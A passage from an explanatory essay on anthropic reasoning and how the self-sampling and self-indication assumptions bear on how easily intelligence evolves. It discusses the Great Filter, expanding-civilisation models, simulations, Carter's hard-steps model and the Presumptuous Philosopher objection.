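The number of observers in each civilisation must also be independent of p. If civilisations had a hundred times as many members under Hard as under Easy, the advantage of Easy would fall from 10,000:1 to 100:1. But only members with the inhabitants' evidence count. If a civilisation later fills a galaxy, the people living then know that they are in a galactic civilisation, so they don't count. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, consider it "probably hopeless" to estimate the total number of observers in a universe, since such later populations would presumably dominate it, but they show that the total cancels, as the size of the reference class did.

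### The logarithmic prior under SIA

With the logarithmic prior, switching from SSA to SIA makes the answer independent of the number of planets and of how small p could be, as long as the range of p covers many orders of magnitude. The prior density of p is proportional to 1/p, and SIA multiplies it by pN. The factors of p cancel, leaving the constant N. Every value of p between 10⁻¹² and 1 therefore has the same posterior density, so the posterior probability that p exceeds 0.001 is 0.999.

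The prior probability is spread equally over the twelve bands, each a factor of ten wide. In the posterior, each band has ten times the probability of the band below it. The highest band, from 0.1 to 1, has 90 per cent, the next has 9 per cent, and the other ten share the last 1 per cent. Half of the posterior probability lies above p = 0.5, where most planets with life produce a civilisation.

If we extend the prior down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the probability that p exceeds 0.001 is still 0.999. The extra 88 bands have most of the prior probability, but together they have less than one part in a hundred billion of the posterior. The number of planets doesn't affect this result either, whereas SSA with a narrow reference class gave 0.999 only when a single planet had life.

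Shulman and Bostrom compare two extreme scenarios, Non-hard Intelligence and Hard Intelligence. Under SIA, someone who starts out thinking the two equally probable ends up thinking Non-hard Intelligence about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable, because it implies that many times more planets with observers like us. Suppose they had started instead from biological evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable than Non-hard Intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom say that a user of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. The bet breaks even at odds of 10¹² to 1, and the odds under SIA would still be about 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1. Critics of SIA see such confidence as a reason to reject the assumption.

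### The Great Filter

In the million-planet example no civilisation can detect another. In reality we have looked for others and found none, and this is part of our evidence. SIA counts only observers who share it. If civilisations were very common and spread across space, most places would already be occupied, and few people would look up at an apparently empty sky. A very high p could therefore lower the number of observers like us. (So could very fast evolution, because our evidence includes our arrival 4.5 billion years after Earth formed.)

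The economist Robin Hanson called whatever obstacles keep most lifeless planets from giving rise to visible, expanding civilisations the *Great Filter*. Some may lie in our past, such as the origin of life or the evolution of intelligence, and others may lie ahead, such as self-destruction or the impossibility of interstellar travel. We see no such civilisations, which is evidence that the filter as a whole is strong but doesn't show where the obstacles are.

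*Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (Grace 2010) argues that SIA makes weak past obstacles more probable, because they let more planets reach our stage. But the obstacles that make up the filter have a minimum total strength, so if the past ones are weak, the future ones must be strong. Grace's blog post *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* illustrates this with three worlds whose total populations are in the ratio 3:5:7. When the observers learn that they are at the middle stage of development, the ratio becomes 1:1:3, and SIA favours the world where the filter comes after that stage. Grace adds that with a realistic number of planets the 3 would be enormous.

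Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, an article based on interviews with Shulman, states the argument using two probabilities. Let d be the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our level, and let e be the chance that such a civilisation expands between galaxies. Suppose we infer from the empty sky that d × e is about 10⁻¹⁰, and we spread our prior for d evenly over the logarithm from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1. Before we apply SIA, the chance that d is above 0.1 is only 10 per cent. SIA multiplies the prior by d and makes it uniform, just as it did with p, so the chance rises to 90 per cent. If d is above 0.1, then e must be below 10⁻⁹, which means that fewer than one in a billion civilisations at our level will expand between galaxies.

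Hanson accepted the result. Overcoming Bias' *Very Bad News* reports that, given a Great Filter, self-indication "implies doom". But extinction is only one possible late obstacle. Shulman and Bostrom also mention that interstellar travel may be practically impossible, or that advanced civilisations may forbid newcomers from doing anything easily detectable. Under the self-indication assumption, even someone who initially gave such explanations a total probability of 0.1 per cent would come to prefer them to the hypothesis that intelligence is extremely rare. If observers like us are a trillion times more common under these explanations, for example, the odds move from about 1,000 to 1 against to a billion to 1 in favour.

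SSA can also favour a late filter, but only with certain reference classes. *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, Grace's summary of the thesis, explains that if the class includes us and similar people in the future, a strong filter between us and them makes our stage a larger share of the class. If the class also includes creatures at earlier stages, SSA supports weaker filters between those stages and ours. Grace's conclusion about the future therefore depends less on SIA than the conclusion that intelligence evolves easily does.

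A late filter removes the apparent conflict between easy evolution and an empty sky. Shulman and Bostrom say this would seem to leave the evolutionary argument for AI sound for anyone who accepts SIA. They also report Grace's observation that if a filter ahead of us stops nearly everyone from expanding, AI powerful enough for interstellar travel becomes less probable, because advanced AI should be better than people at overcoming the barriers to such travel. SIA would then support the claim that intelligence evolves easily, but count against the most powerful kind of AI.

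### Expanding civilisations

*SIA won't doom you* objects that Grace's argument leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy and the universe are, and the empty sky is more surprising the longer others have had to reach us. The physicist S. Jay Olson includes time in a model of civilisations that spread from galaxy to galaxy.

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, assumes that such civilisations appear at random places, at an unknown average rate, and that each then expands in all directions at the same speed, v, measured as a fraction of the speed of light. A faraway civilisation is in principle visible to us if its light has reached us and its spacecraft have not. The paper uses a logarithmic prior for the rate. Under SIA, a higher rate gains weight because it implies more civilisations at our stage, but loses weight because it leaves less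 of the universe unoccupied.

Let x be the expected number of expanding civilisations that appeared close enough and early enough for their light to have reached us. The volume from which their spacecraft could have reached us is v³ times the volume from which their light could have. The chance that none has taken over our region is therefore exp(−v³x). The prior density of x is proportional to 1/x, and SIA multiplies it by x and by the chance that our region is unoccupied, which gives a posterior density of v³ exp(−v³x). For a given x, the chance that no expanding civilisation is visible in the rest of the volume is exp(−(1 − v³)x). Multiplying these two expressions gives v³ exp(−x), and integrating over all x gives v³ as the probability that we see no expanding civilisation.

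The probability that at least one expanding civilisation is visible is therefore 1 − v³. Olson also shows that the expected number of visible ones is 1/v³ − 1:

| Speed of expansion (fraction of light speed) | Chance that at least one is visible | Expected number visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 7 |
| 0.8 | 49% | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 27% | 0.37 |

Neither formula includes the rate of planet formation or the width of the prior. However wide the prior is, the posterior for the rate at which civilisations appear spans about three orders of magnitude. Searches for expanding civilisations have covered only nearby galaxies, so the prediction can still be tested. If a complete survey of the sky found none, the expected rate would fall by a factor of 1/v³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, that factor is eight.

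A similar model allows a direct comparison with SSA. Hart (1975) and Tipler (1980) argued that self-copying probes could have crossed our galaxy many times over, so their absence suggests that no other technological species ever arose in it. Kipping's *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) extends this argument to the whole universe. Suppose that probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the first ones could have set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If probes had ever set out from one galaxy in a million, they would have reached half the universe by now. At nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

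Kipping finds that under SSA, the fact that we exist in an unoccupied region is, by itself, almost no evidence about how much of the universe is occupied. Even if probes had filled 99.9 per cent of it, observers could arise in the remaining gaps, and they would all find their surroundings empty. SSA is neutral between Easy and Hard in the same way.

Under SIA, the number of observers in regions that probes haven't reached matters. Kipping assumes that observers arise in proportion to the rate at which civilisations launch probes, λ. The number of observers like us is then proportional to λ × exp(−kλ), where exp(−kλ) is the fraction of the universe that the probes haven't reached and k depends on their speed and starting date. This number is greatest at λ = 1/k, when probes have filled about 63 per cent of the universe. At a tenth of that rate, it falls to about a quarter of its maximum because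 few civilisations arise. At ten times the rate, it falls to about 1/800 of its maximum because few empty places remain.

In Kipping's example with slow probes, the favoured rate is about one launch per 70 quadrillion stars. If every civilisation launched probes, intelligence would be just as rare. Unless planets with life were extremely rare, p would then be far below its value under Very Hard. SIA therefore doesn't favour easy evolution if we are certain that civilisations expand.

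Olson and Ord also examine what happens when the fraction of civilisations that expand, q, is unknown. The empty sky limits the rate of expanding civilisations, which is the rate of civilisations at our stage multiplied by q. If q is a thousand times smaller, civilisations like ours can be a thousand times more common without filling the sky, and SIA multiplies the weight of that hypothesis by a thousand. With a logarithmic prior for the rate of civilisations, SIA divides the prior for each value of q by q. Someone who initially thought q was equally likely to be one half or one in 10,000 would end up favouring the lower figure by 5,000 to 1.

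SIA likewise divides the prior for each speed by v³. If 0.1 and 0.9 of the speed of light seemed equally probable beforehand, the slower speed becomes 729 times as probable as the faster one. Olson and Ord treat this as a testable prediction about technology, since engineers are already working on a spacecraft meant to travel at a fifth of the speed of light.

In these models, SIA makes it probable that intelligence evolves easily only by making it improbable that civilisations expand. Kipping adds that if expansion were impossible, SIA would predict a crowded universe, which conflicts with our failure to find anyone. But civilisations that don't expand would be hard to detect, and searches have covered only a small part of the possible signals, so finding none is much weaker evidence against them than against expanding civilisations.

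### Simulated observers

All these models include only observers who evolved. An advanced civilisation might also run detailed computer simulations of people, and if those people were conscious, some of them could have exactly our evidence. In his simulation argument, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: civilisations like ours almost never become advanced enough to run such simulations, those that do run hardly any, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

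Without SIA, we can accept this argument and still believe that we are not simulated, for example because we doubt that a simulation could be conscious. Under SIA, such doubts have to be extremely strong to support that belief. Suppose we give a one-in-a-million chance to the hypothesis that simulated people are conscious and that a trillion of them share our evidence for every person who evolved. SIA multiplies the odds for this hypothesis by about a trillion, which raises them to about a million to one in its favour.

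Xu argues that the possibility of simulations overturns the conclusion that the filter lies ahead. A universe full of short-lived civilisations has many observers at our stage, but a universe where a few civilisations expand and run simulations could have far more. If each galaxy held a trillion times as many people with our evidence in the second case, SIA would favour that case by a trillion to one, other things being equal. Ruling out simulations altogether restores Grace's result, because the simulated people are no longer counted.

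Simulations also weaken the inference about evolution. If we are simulated, the relevant p is the chance that intelligence evolves on a living planet in the simulators' world. A higher p makes it more likely that some civilisation there takes over the available resources and uses them for simulations. After that, further civilisations add few observers, because they compete for the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA then favours intelligence evolving often enough for civilisations to claim a large share of those resources, but gives little reason to think it evolves more often than that.

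The following calculation appears in neither article, but it applies their premise to the million-planet example. Suppose the million planets make up the whole region a civilisation could take over, and every civilisation tries to do so. The region will then contain about the same number of simulated people with our evidence whether it produces ten civilisations or 100,000. The weight of each hypothesis is therefore its prior multiplied by the chance that at least one civilisation arises, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the SSA formula, so Easy and Hard come out almost even again.

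If only one civilisation in a thousand expands, we should expect 100 expanding civilisations in the region under Easy and 0.01 under Hard, so SIA favours Easy by about 100 to 1. This is still substantial, though much less than the original 10,000 to 1. The strength of the inference now depends on how many planets one civilisation could reach and how often civilisations expand. If the region had 10²⁰ living planets instead of a million, and one civilisation in a thousand expanded, the evidence would hardly distinguish a p of 1 in 10 from a p of 1 in a billion. It would still count overwhelmingly against a p of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom therefore say that SIA leaves Hard Intelligence with negligible probability, even when they allow for simulations.

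Ruling out a p of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is not enough for the evolutionary argument, because p could still be as low as 1 in a billion. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that SIA and the simulation hypothesis together support the feasibility of AI without evidence from biology, because advanced AI would make it easier to create very large simulated populations.

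## What do the timing of evolution and repeated inventions add?

Every evolved civilisation finds that it evolved, but one may find that it appeared early in its planet's habitable life and another that it appeared near the end. Since we could have found a different date, the selection effect doesn't cancel the evidence the date provides, and the same is true of echolocation. Users of SSA especially need such evidence, because for them the bare fact that we evolved gives almost no reason to favour Easy or Hard.

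### Carter's coincidence

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. The Sun is slowly growing brighter, and in roughly 1.1 billion years it will make Earth uninhabitable. Evolution therefore took about four fifths of the available time to produce us.

Carter drew attention to this in 1983, in the same paper as the mousetrap. The Sun's lifetime depends on nuclear physics, while the pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection. If the two are unrelated, one would expect them to differ by many orders of magnitude, and yet they agree to within a factor of about two. (Carter thought Earth would stay habitable for ten billion years, so on his figures we arrived about halfway through.)

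*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tests how often unrelated timescales agree by chance. Only 38 of roughly 3,000 radioactive nuclides (1.3 per cent) have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. The average over three such examples is 2.6 per cent.

Carter considered how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a civilisation on a planet that stayed habitable for ever. If this average were much shorter than the time planets actually stay habitable, most civilisations would appear on young planets, and ours probably would have too. If the two times were about equal, that would be an unexplained coincidence. If the average were much longer, most planets would never produce a civilisation, and the few that did would have to do so before they became uninhabitable, often fairly late. Carter therefore preferred the third possibility and concluded that civilisations like ours are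 rare.

### The hard-steps model

Carter turned this reasoning into a model in which a civilisation requires n *hard steps*, evolutionary changes whose expected waiting times each exceed the time T for which the planet stays habitable. The steps must happen in a fixed order. Once the previous step is complete, step i has a constant chance λᵢ of happening per unit of time, so its expected waiting time is 1/λᵢ.

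If every waiting time is much longer than T, the probability density for the steps happening at any particular set of dates, in the right order, is very nearly λ₁λ₂…λₙ. To find the chance that all of them happen by time t, we add up this density over every ordered set of dates before t. The total volume of those sets is tⁿ/n!, so:

P(all n steps by t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Only planets that finish by time T ever have a civilisation. Dividing by the same expression with T in place of t gives the chance that a successful planet finishes by t:

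P(all n steps by t, given success by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The corresponding density for the arrival date is n·tⁿ⁻¹/Tⁿ. The λs have cancelled, so the density doesn't depend on how hard the steps are, as long as they are all hard.

On a successful planet, the dates of the n steps behave like n points scattered at random over a habitable period of length T and then put in order. On average, they divide the period into n + 1 equal parts, so the last step comes at nT/(n + 1), leaving T/(n + 1) before the period ends.

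*The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) illustrates this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks have one to five dials and take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In the successful attempts, the locks take on average 0.0096, 0.075, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, with another 0.24 hours left over. The two easy locks take about their usual time, but the 10-hour and 100-hour locks take equally long. If the last lock took a million years on average instead, success would be nearly 90 million times rarer, but the average times in successful attempts would hardly change.

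### How many steps were there?

For Earth, t is 4.5 billion years and T is 5.6 billion, so t/T is about 0.80. The chance that a successful planet finishes as early as Earth did is 0.80 raised to the power n:

| Number of hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Chance of finishing at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 22% |
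| 13 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 3 in 10 billion |

Shulman and Bostrom report a calculation by Hanson that gives a nearly identical figure, 21 per cent, for seven steps. Seven hard steps are therefore quite compatible with the date at which we evolved. A hundred are not, because nearly every civilisation would then appear shortly before its planet became uninhabitable.

The timing gives only a loose estimate below that limit. The density at our arrival date is highest for five steps, but only about twice as high as for one step. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when he thought that half of the habitable period remained. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) raised the estimate to between four and eight because climate model estimates of the remaining time had fallen to about a billion years. His list of six is the origin of life, photosynthesising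 bacteria, cells with nuclei, sex, large animals and ourselves. He thought five steps fitted better if life started on Earth, and six if it started on Mars.

The model also makes it unlikely that several hard steps fell within a short time. If there were seven hard steps and the last has just happened, the other six are scattered at random over 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of those six fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step happened in that time, and suggest that this may help show where the difficulties in designing AI lie.

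These limits apply only to steps that evolution can keep attempting. Hanson distinguishes such steps from those that succeed or fail once and for all, such as the formation of the right kind of solar system. One-shot steps take almost no time on the planets where they succeed, so our past could include any number of them, however improbable, without affecting the dates.

Brain design could contain such a step. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly, but that the first design to appear fills all the available niches and usually can't evolve into one that supports human-level intelligence. Most planets would then keep a poor design, while the few with a good one would have a history that looked ordinary.

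Catastrophes could also make the count too low. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* extends the model to include disasters that undo a step, for instance by wiping out the organisms that made it. Planets that complete all the steps then tend to be those where the remaining steps followed quickly, before the next disaster, so hard steps can come in rapid clusters. Shulman and Bostrom consider the same possibility but expect a smaller effect at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a long quiet period also gives evolution more time to complete the steps.

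### The same dates under SSA and SIA

Carter's model divides by the chance of success, which amounts to applying SSA with a narrow reference class. If the universe is large enough for some civilisation to exist in any case, the λs drop out.

Under SIA we don't divide, and what counts is the number of civilisations that share our date. With N living planets, the number that appear at about time t is proportional to:

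N × λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ⁻¹ / (n − 1)!

The number of civilisations with our date still depends on the λs, the rates of the hard steps. If there are four hard steps and each is ten times easier, that number is 10⁴ times larger, and under SIA the hypothesis that the steps are this much easier gains the same factor in weight. Under SSA its weight doesn't change. Both results hold only while the steps remain hard. Once the waiting times get close to the age of Earth, making the steps easier means that more and more civilisations appear too early to share our date.

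With a single step we can calculate the whole effect. The density for its happening at time t is λe^(−λt), which is the weight under SIA, apart from the prior and the constant N. For SSA we divide this by 1 − e^(−λT), the chance that the step happens at all. The last two columns of the table give each weight as a fraction of the highest possible weight under the same rule:

| Expected waiting time (billion years) | Chance of success in 5.6 billion years | Weight under SSA | Weight under SIA |
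|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.999% | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 4.5 | 71% | 0.64 | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.0006% | 1.00 | 0.00001 |

Under both rules, our late arrival is strong evidence against very short waiting times, but the rules treat long ones differently. Under SSA the weight rises to a plateau, so a waiting time of a thousand billion years fits our arrival date as well as one of a million billion. Under SIA the weight peaks at 4.5 billion years, the time evolution took on Earth, and then falls in proportion to λ. At the peak, about seven in ten planets with life produce a civilisation before they become uninhabitable. Shulman and Bostrom likewise say that SIA combined with our late arrival seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but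 not on every planet with life.

Adding the date to the million-planet example makes little difference. Suppose that each of the three hypotheses involves a single step, with a rate that gives its value of p. Under SSA, the date then favours Hard over Easy by only about 3 per cent. Under SIA, the odds for Easy over Hard fall from 10,000 to 1 to about 9,700 to 1. The effect is small because even when p is 1 in 10, the step is slow enough for late arrivals to be common.

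The date is therefore evidence against the hypothesis that nearly every living planet produces intelligence quickly, but we can't use it to distinguish odds of 1 in 10 from 1 in 100,000. Carter's conclusion that intelligence is rare also depends on the prior. If we spread our belief over waiting times that span many orders of magnitude and then rule out the short ones, most of the remaining belief will be on very long ones. Brewer and colleagues call our arrival near the end of Earth's habitable period only "weak evidence" that intelligence develops slowly.

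### Four dated transitions

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed calculation of this kind in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*. They fix the number of steps at four and use the dates to estimate the waiting times, rather than assuming that the steps are hard and estimating their number. The four steps are the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and intelligence.

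For each transition, the paper uses a logarithmic prior for the expected waiting time, from 10⁻¹⁴ billion years, roughly the time in which fast-growing bacteria double, to 10¹⁰ billion years. It divides the likelihood of the fossil dates by the chance that every transition happens before Earth becomes uninhabitable. As the expected waiting times grow, the result levels off at a constant above zero, as in the SSA column above.

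The table shows how the dates change the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a given chance of producing intelligence:

| Transitions included | More than 1 in 100: prior | More than 1 in 100: posterior | More than 1 in 10¹²: prior | More than 1 in 10¹²: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 66% | 25% |
| Also cells with nuclei | 27% | 0.2% | 51% | 5.9% |
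| Also sexual reproduction | 18% | 0.03% | 39% | 1.4% |

These changes are large, but they come from ruling out short waiting times. More than half of the prior's range is waiting times below a billion years, and the dates rule out most of those. Their probability moves to the longer waiting times, where the dates give little evidence for one over another.

The result therefore depends on how long the prior allows the waiting times to be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, with three transitions, lowering the upper limit on these times to about 40 billion years gives a 10 per cent probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 in 10 chance of producing intelligence. Lowering the limit to about 6 billion years raises that probability to 50 per cent.

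They consider such limits unreasonably low, because a transition might depend on a rare combination of changes. If it needs N particular yes-or-no elements to occur together by chance, its rate falls as 2⁻ᴺ, so a hundred elements reduce it by a factor of about 10³⁰. But natural selection can favour the elements one at a time, and then the calculation doesn't apply. We can't determine from the fossil dates which of these happened. A biologist with good evidence for a gradual path to a transition could reasonably give the very long waiting times much less weight than this prior does.

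Better dates would not help much either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that even if we had fossils of cells with nuclei from three billion years ago, expected waiting times of over a trillion years would still be possible. A second, independent origin would rule out extremely long waits, because the chance of a repeat falls to zero as the expected wait grows. Evidence that life began within about five million years of Earth becoming habitable would also rule them out.

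They also repeat the calculation under SIA, which eliminates the extremely slow rates and leaves a high probability that intelligence evolves reliably. The claim in their title therefore holds only if one rejects SIA, which they are inclined to do because of its other consequences.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that planets around red dwarfs, small stars that last about a trillion years, are less habitable than Earth by a factor of more than 10,000. In the hard-steps model, the chance of success is proportional to Tⁿ, so a planet that stays habitable 200 times as long as Earth has 40,000 times the chance with two steps and over a billion times with four. Red dwarfs are also far more common than stars like the Sun. If their planets were as suitable for life as Earth, nearly all civilisations would orbit red dwarfs, and ours would be very unusual. Researchers may be able to test the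 prediction with climate models.

The astrobiologist Charles Lineweaver, reviewing the paper in Inference (2022), objects to applying its results to other planets. Evolution elsewhere need not pass through the transitions in our own ancestry, so he compares the calculation to using the history of English vowels to predict vowel changes on other planets. Hanson replied in a letter to Inference (2022) that Earth is informative even if planets differ greatly. Planets with a better chance of producing a civilisation are more likely to have one, so Earth's chance should be typical of planets that produced one and higher than that of most others. If a civilisation was improbable here, it should be even more improbable on the average planet. This answers the objection about differences between planets, but it still requires a general category such as "civilisation" that could include beings with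 a quite different history, and Lineweaver doubts that there is one.

### An Earth without hard steps

Carter rejected short waiting times because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why our arrival should have been delayed. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that geology provides several reasons. Earth was unfit for humans for most of its history. Its atmosphere had almost no oxygen until about 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen didn't settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago. People can't live permanently with much less than 55 per cent of the present level. On these figures, Earth has been suitable for humans for only the last 9 per cent of its existence, and we appeared soon after it became suitable.

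In Mills and colleagues' alternative model, each major transition was fairly probable once the environment allowed it, and slow geological changes determined when that was. But each transition seems to have happened only once, which is a main reason for thinking them hard. Mills and colleagues offer two explanations. The first organisms to make a transition may have prevented others from repeating it by occupying the niche or changing the environment. Or the transition may have happened several times, with only one line of descendants surviving.

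Their example of the second is photosynthesis in cells with nuclei. The ancestors of plants acquired it over a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably not know that photosynthesis had been acquired this way a second time.

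Carter had already considered oxygen in 2007. He thought the rise of oxygen was itself a product of evolution and probably followed from one of the hard steps. He added that if we count Earth as habitable for complex life only during the last billion years, with another billion to come, we arrived halfway through a shorter period, which would fit well with one or two hard steps. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they accept that a version of it would survive if the rise of oxygen was a lucky event.

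In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson concedes that any one of the transitions might have been waiting for the right environment. But he argues that Mills and colleagues don't explain why the gaps between the major transitions are roughly equal to one another and to the time Earth has left, which would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps. He adds that, without hard steps, explaining the empty sky would require either a one-shot step or a late filter.

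The even spacing supports the hard-steps model less than it seems to. The model predicts equal gaps on average, but individual gaps should vary widely, and Hanson calculates a standard deviation of at least 76 per cent of the mean. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between five popular candidate steps average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion, which is more regular than random dates would usually be. People also picked these events from the fossil record with the model in mind.

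The short time left is better evidence, but a rough calculation suggests that it isn't decisive. Suppose geology imposed a delay of between a million years and the whole habitable period, with equal probability for each factor of ten. The chance of a delay longer than a tenth of the habitable period would then be about 27 per cent. With one hard step, the chance of arriving that late is 90 per cent, and with more steps it is higher. Our late arrival would therefore favour hard steps by only three or four to one. It would be even weaker evidence to a geologist who already knew that atmospheres take billions of years to change.

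The disagreement affects SSA more than SIA. If geology explains the delay, short waiting times become possible again, and users of SSA lose a reason for thinking that intelligence is rare. SIA strongly favours a model in which most planets like Earth follow the same slow timetable, because it implies an enormous number of civilisations that appear as late as we did.

Telescopes may help us decide between the models. Mills and colleagues predict that oxygen-rich atmospheres will be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, but such atmospheres should be rare if the evolution of oxygen-producing life is a hard step.

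### The early start of life

Life appeared much earlier in Earth's history than intelligence did. Life's early start is weaker evidence that life begins easily if intelligence usually takes billions of years to follow, because observers would then exist only on planets where life began early. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates how much evidence remains after allowing for this.

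Let t be the time from the first oceans to the earliest evidence of life. If life starts slowly, both life and intelligence are hard steps, and the joint density of their dates is 2/T². The density for life starting within time t and intelligence arriving when it did is therefore 2t/T². If life starts quickly, it is almost certain to have begun within time t, so only intelligence is a hard step, and the density is 1/T. The dates therefore favor a quick start by a factor of T/(2t). Without the selection effect, the factor would be about T/t, so the effect halves the strength of the evidence but doesn't remove it.

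Kipping shows that, in a model with one step from life to intelligence, the odds for a quick start are at least this ratio. The oldest fossils give a t of 0.7 billion years and odds of nearly 4 to 1. A recent genetic estimate puts the last common ancestor of all living things at 4.2 billion years ago, which reduces t to about 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1. With this earlier date, the odds stay above 10 to 1 however long Earth remains habitable.

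Additional hard steps between life and intelligence would weaken this result, because the more steps evolution still had to complete, the earlier life had to begin. If there are n hard steps including the origin of life, the same reasoning gives a ratio of T/(nt). With four hard steps after life began, the odds fall from 13:1 to about 5:1.

Kipping's result is about life, not intelligence. In the million-planet example every planet already has life, so a quick start to life would mean a larger N but the same p. Kipping also says that a quick start wouldn't show that life is common, because Earth-like planets could be rare.

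### Inventions outside our ancestry

A user of SSA can rely on evidence from traits that evolved repeatedly outside our own ancestry, such as echolocation. Shulman and Bostrom apply this to the octopuses and birds that Moravec mentioned. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system, yet octopuses evolved large brains, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and elephants use them. So getting from a worm's nervous system to a brain of that kind probably doesn't take extraordinary luck, at least on a planet like Earth. This removes many of the ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve, and so lowers the total probability that it was hard.

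Traits that evolved repeatedly may still have depended on a lucky step in a shared ancestor. Eyes evolved separately in many animals, but they all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a common ancestor. Similarly, the intelligence of octopuses, crows and humans may depend on some obscure feature of the early worm they all descend from, or on neurons themselves, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once. Lineweaver makes a broader version of this objection, noting that eyes, wings and complex bodies evolved repeatedly only among organisms whose cells have nuclei. An octopus brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't have developed much further.

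The repeated inventions also don't include the step from a crow's intelligence to ours. Lineweaver points out that on continents without human ancestors, nothing like human intelligence evolved in tens of millions of years. But the absence of a second human-level species is weaker evidence that this step is difficult than it first appears, because the first species to build a civilisation will always find that no other species on its planet did so before it, and it may prevent others from doing so later by taking over the planet.

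## Is the self-indication assumption too confident?

Under SIA, the fact that we evolved is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, and it outweighs almost anything a biologist could find. Evidence from fossil dates and octopus brains can therefore change the mind of someone who uses SSA, but mostly adjusts the details for someone who uses SIA. Critics of SIA think no argument from one's own existence should carry so much weight.

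Their objection also affects forecasts of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of that field, repeats Shulman and Bostrom's verdict that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". Shulman and Bostrom are more guarded. They think the problem can be completely solved only if SIA is right, and moderately solved otherwise.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

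The best-known objection to SIA is a story by Bostrom called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. According to T1, the universe is finite and contains a trillion trillion observers (10²⁴). According to T2, it is also finite but much larger, with a trillion trillion trillion observers (10³⁶). The theoretical arguments support both equally, and the physicists are about to do a simple experiment that will rule one of them out. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is already about a trillion times more probable than T1.

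The philosopher has simply applied SIA, multiplying each theory's prior of one half by the number of observers it predicts. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, regard the result as "something close to a reductio", a conclusion absurd enough to refute the assumption behind it.

Bostrom and Ćirković add a second story, which comes closer to the question of evolution. T3 and T4 agree about the size of the universe, but under T4 each region contains on average a trillion times as many observers. Under both theories, civilisations are too far apart for anyone to expect to see another, but the universe is so vast that it almost certainly contains many quintillions of them. The philosopher announces that T3 has a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true. The physicists offer to pay him a thousand dollars if their experiment favours T4, provided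 he pays them ten thousand if it favours T3. He accepts and loses. But the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, so he still puts the odds for T4 at a million to one. He gladly bets again, and Bostrom and Ćirković think he is making a fool of himself.

Easy and Hard, like T4 and T3, describe the same planets and differ only in how many of them have civilisations. In the million-planet example, though, SIA favours Easy by only 10,000 to 1, so one experiment as reliable as the physicists' could make Hard a hundred times more probable than Easy. The philosopher, too, would reach even odds after a second result for T3, and a third would lead him to favour it. Users of SIA do learn from experiments, but they may need a great many of them.

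The two stories also differ in whether SIA agrees with ordinary sampling. Suppose an astronomer examines one small region at random and finds a civilisation there. The finding favours T4 over T3 by a trillion to one, and nobody would call the astronomer presumptuous for saying so. But if civilisations are equally common per unit of volume under T1 and T2, the finding favours neither. One could therefore accept the philosopher's reasoning about how common observers are while rejecting his reasoning about the size of the universe.

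### When the biology disagrees

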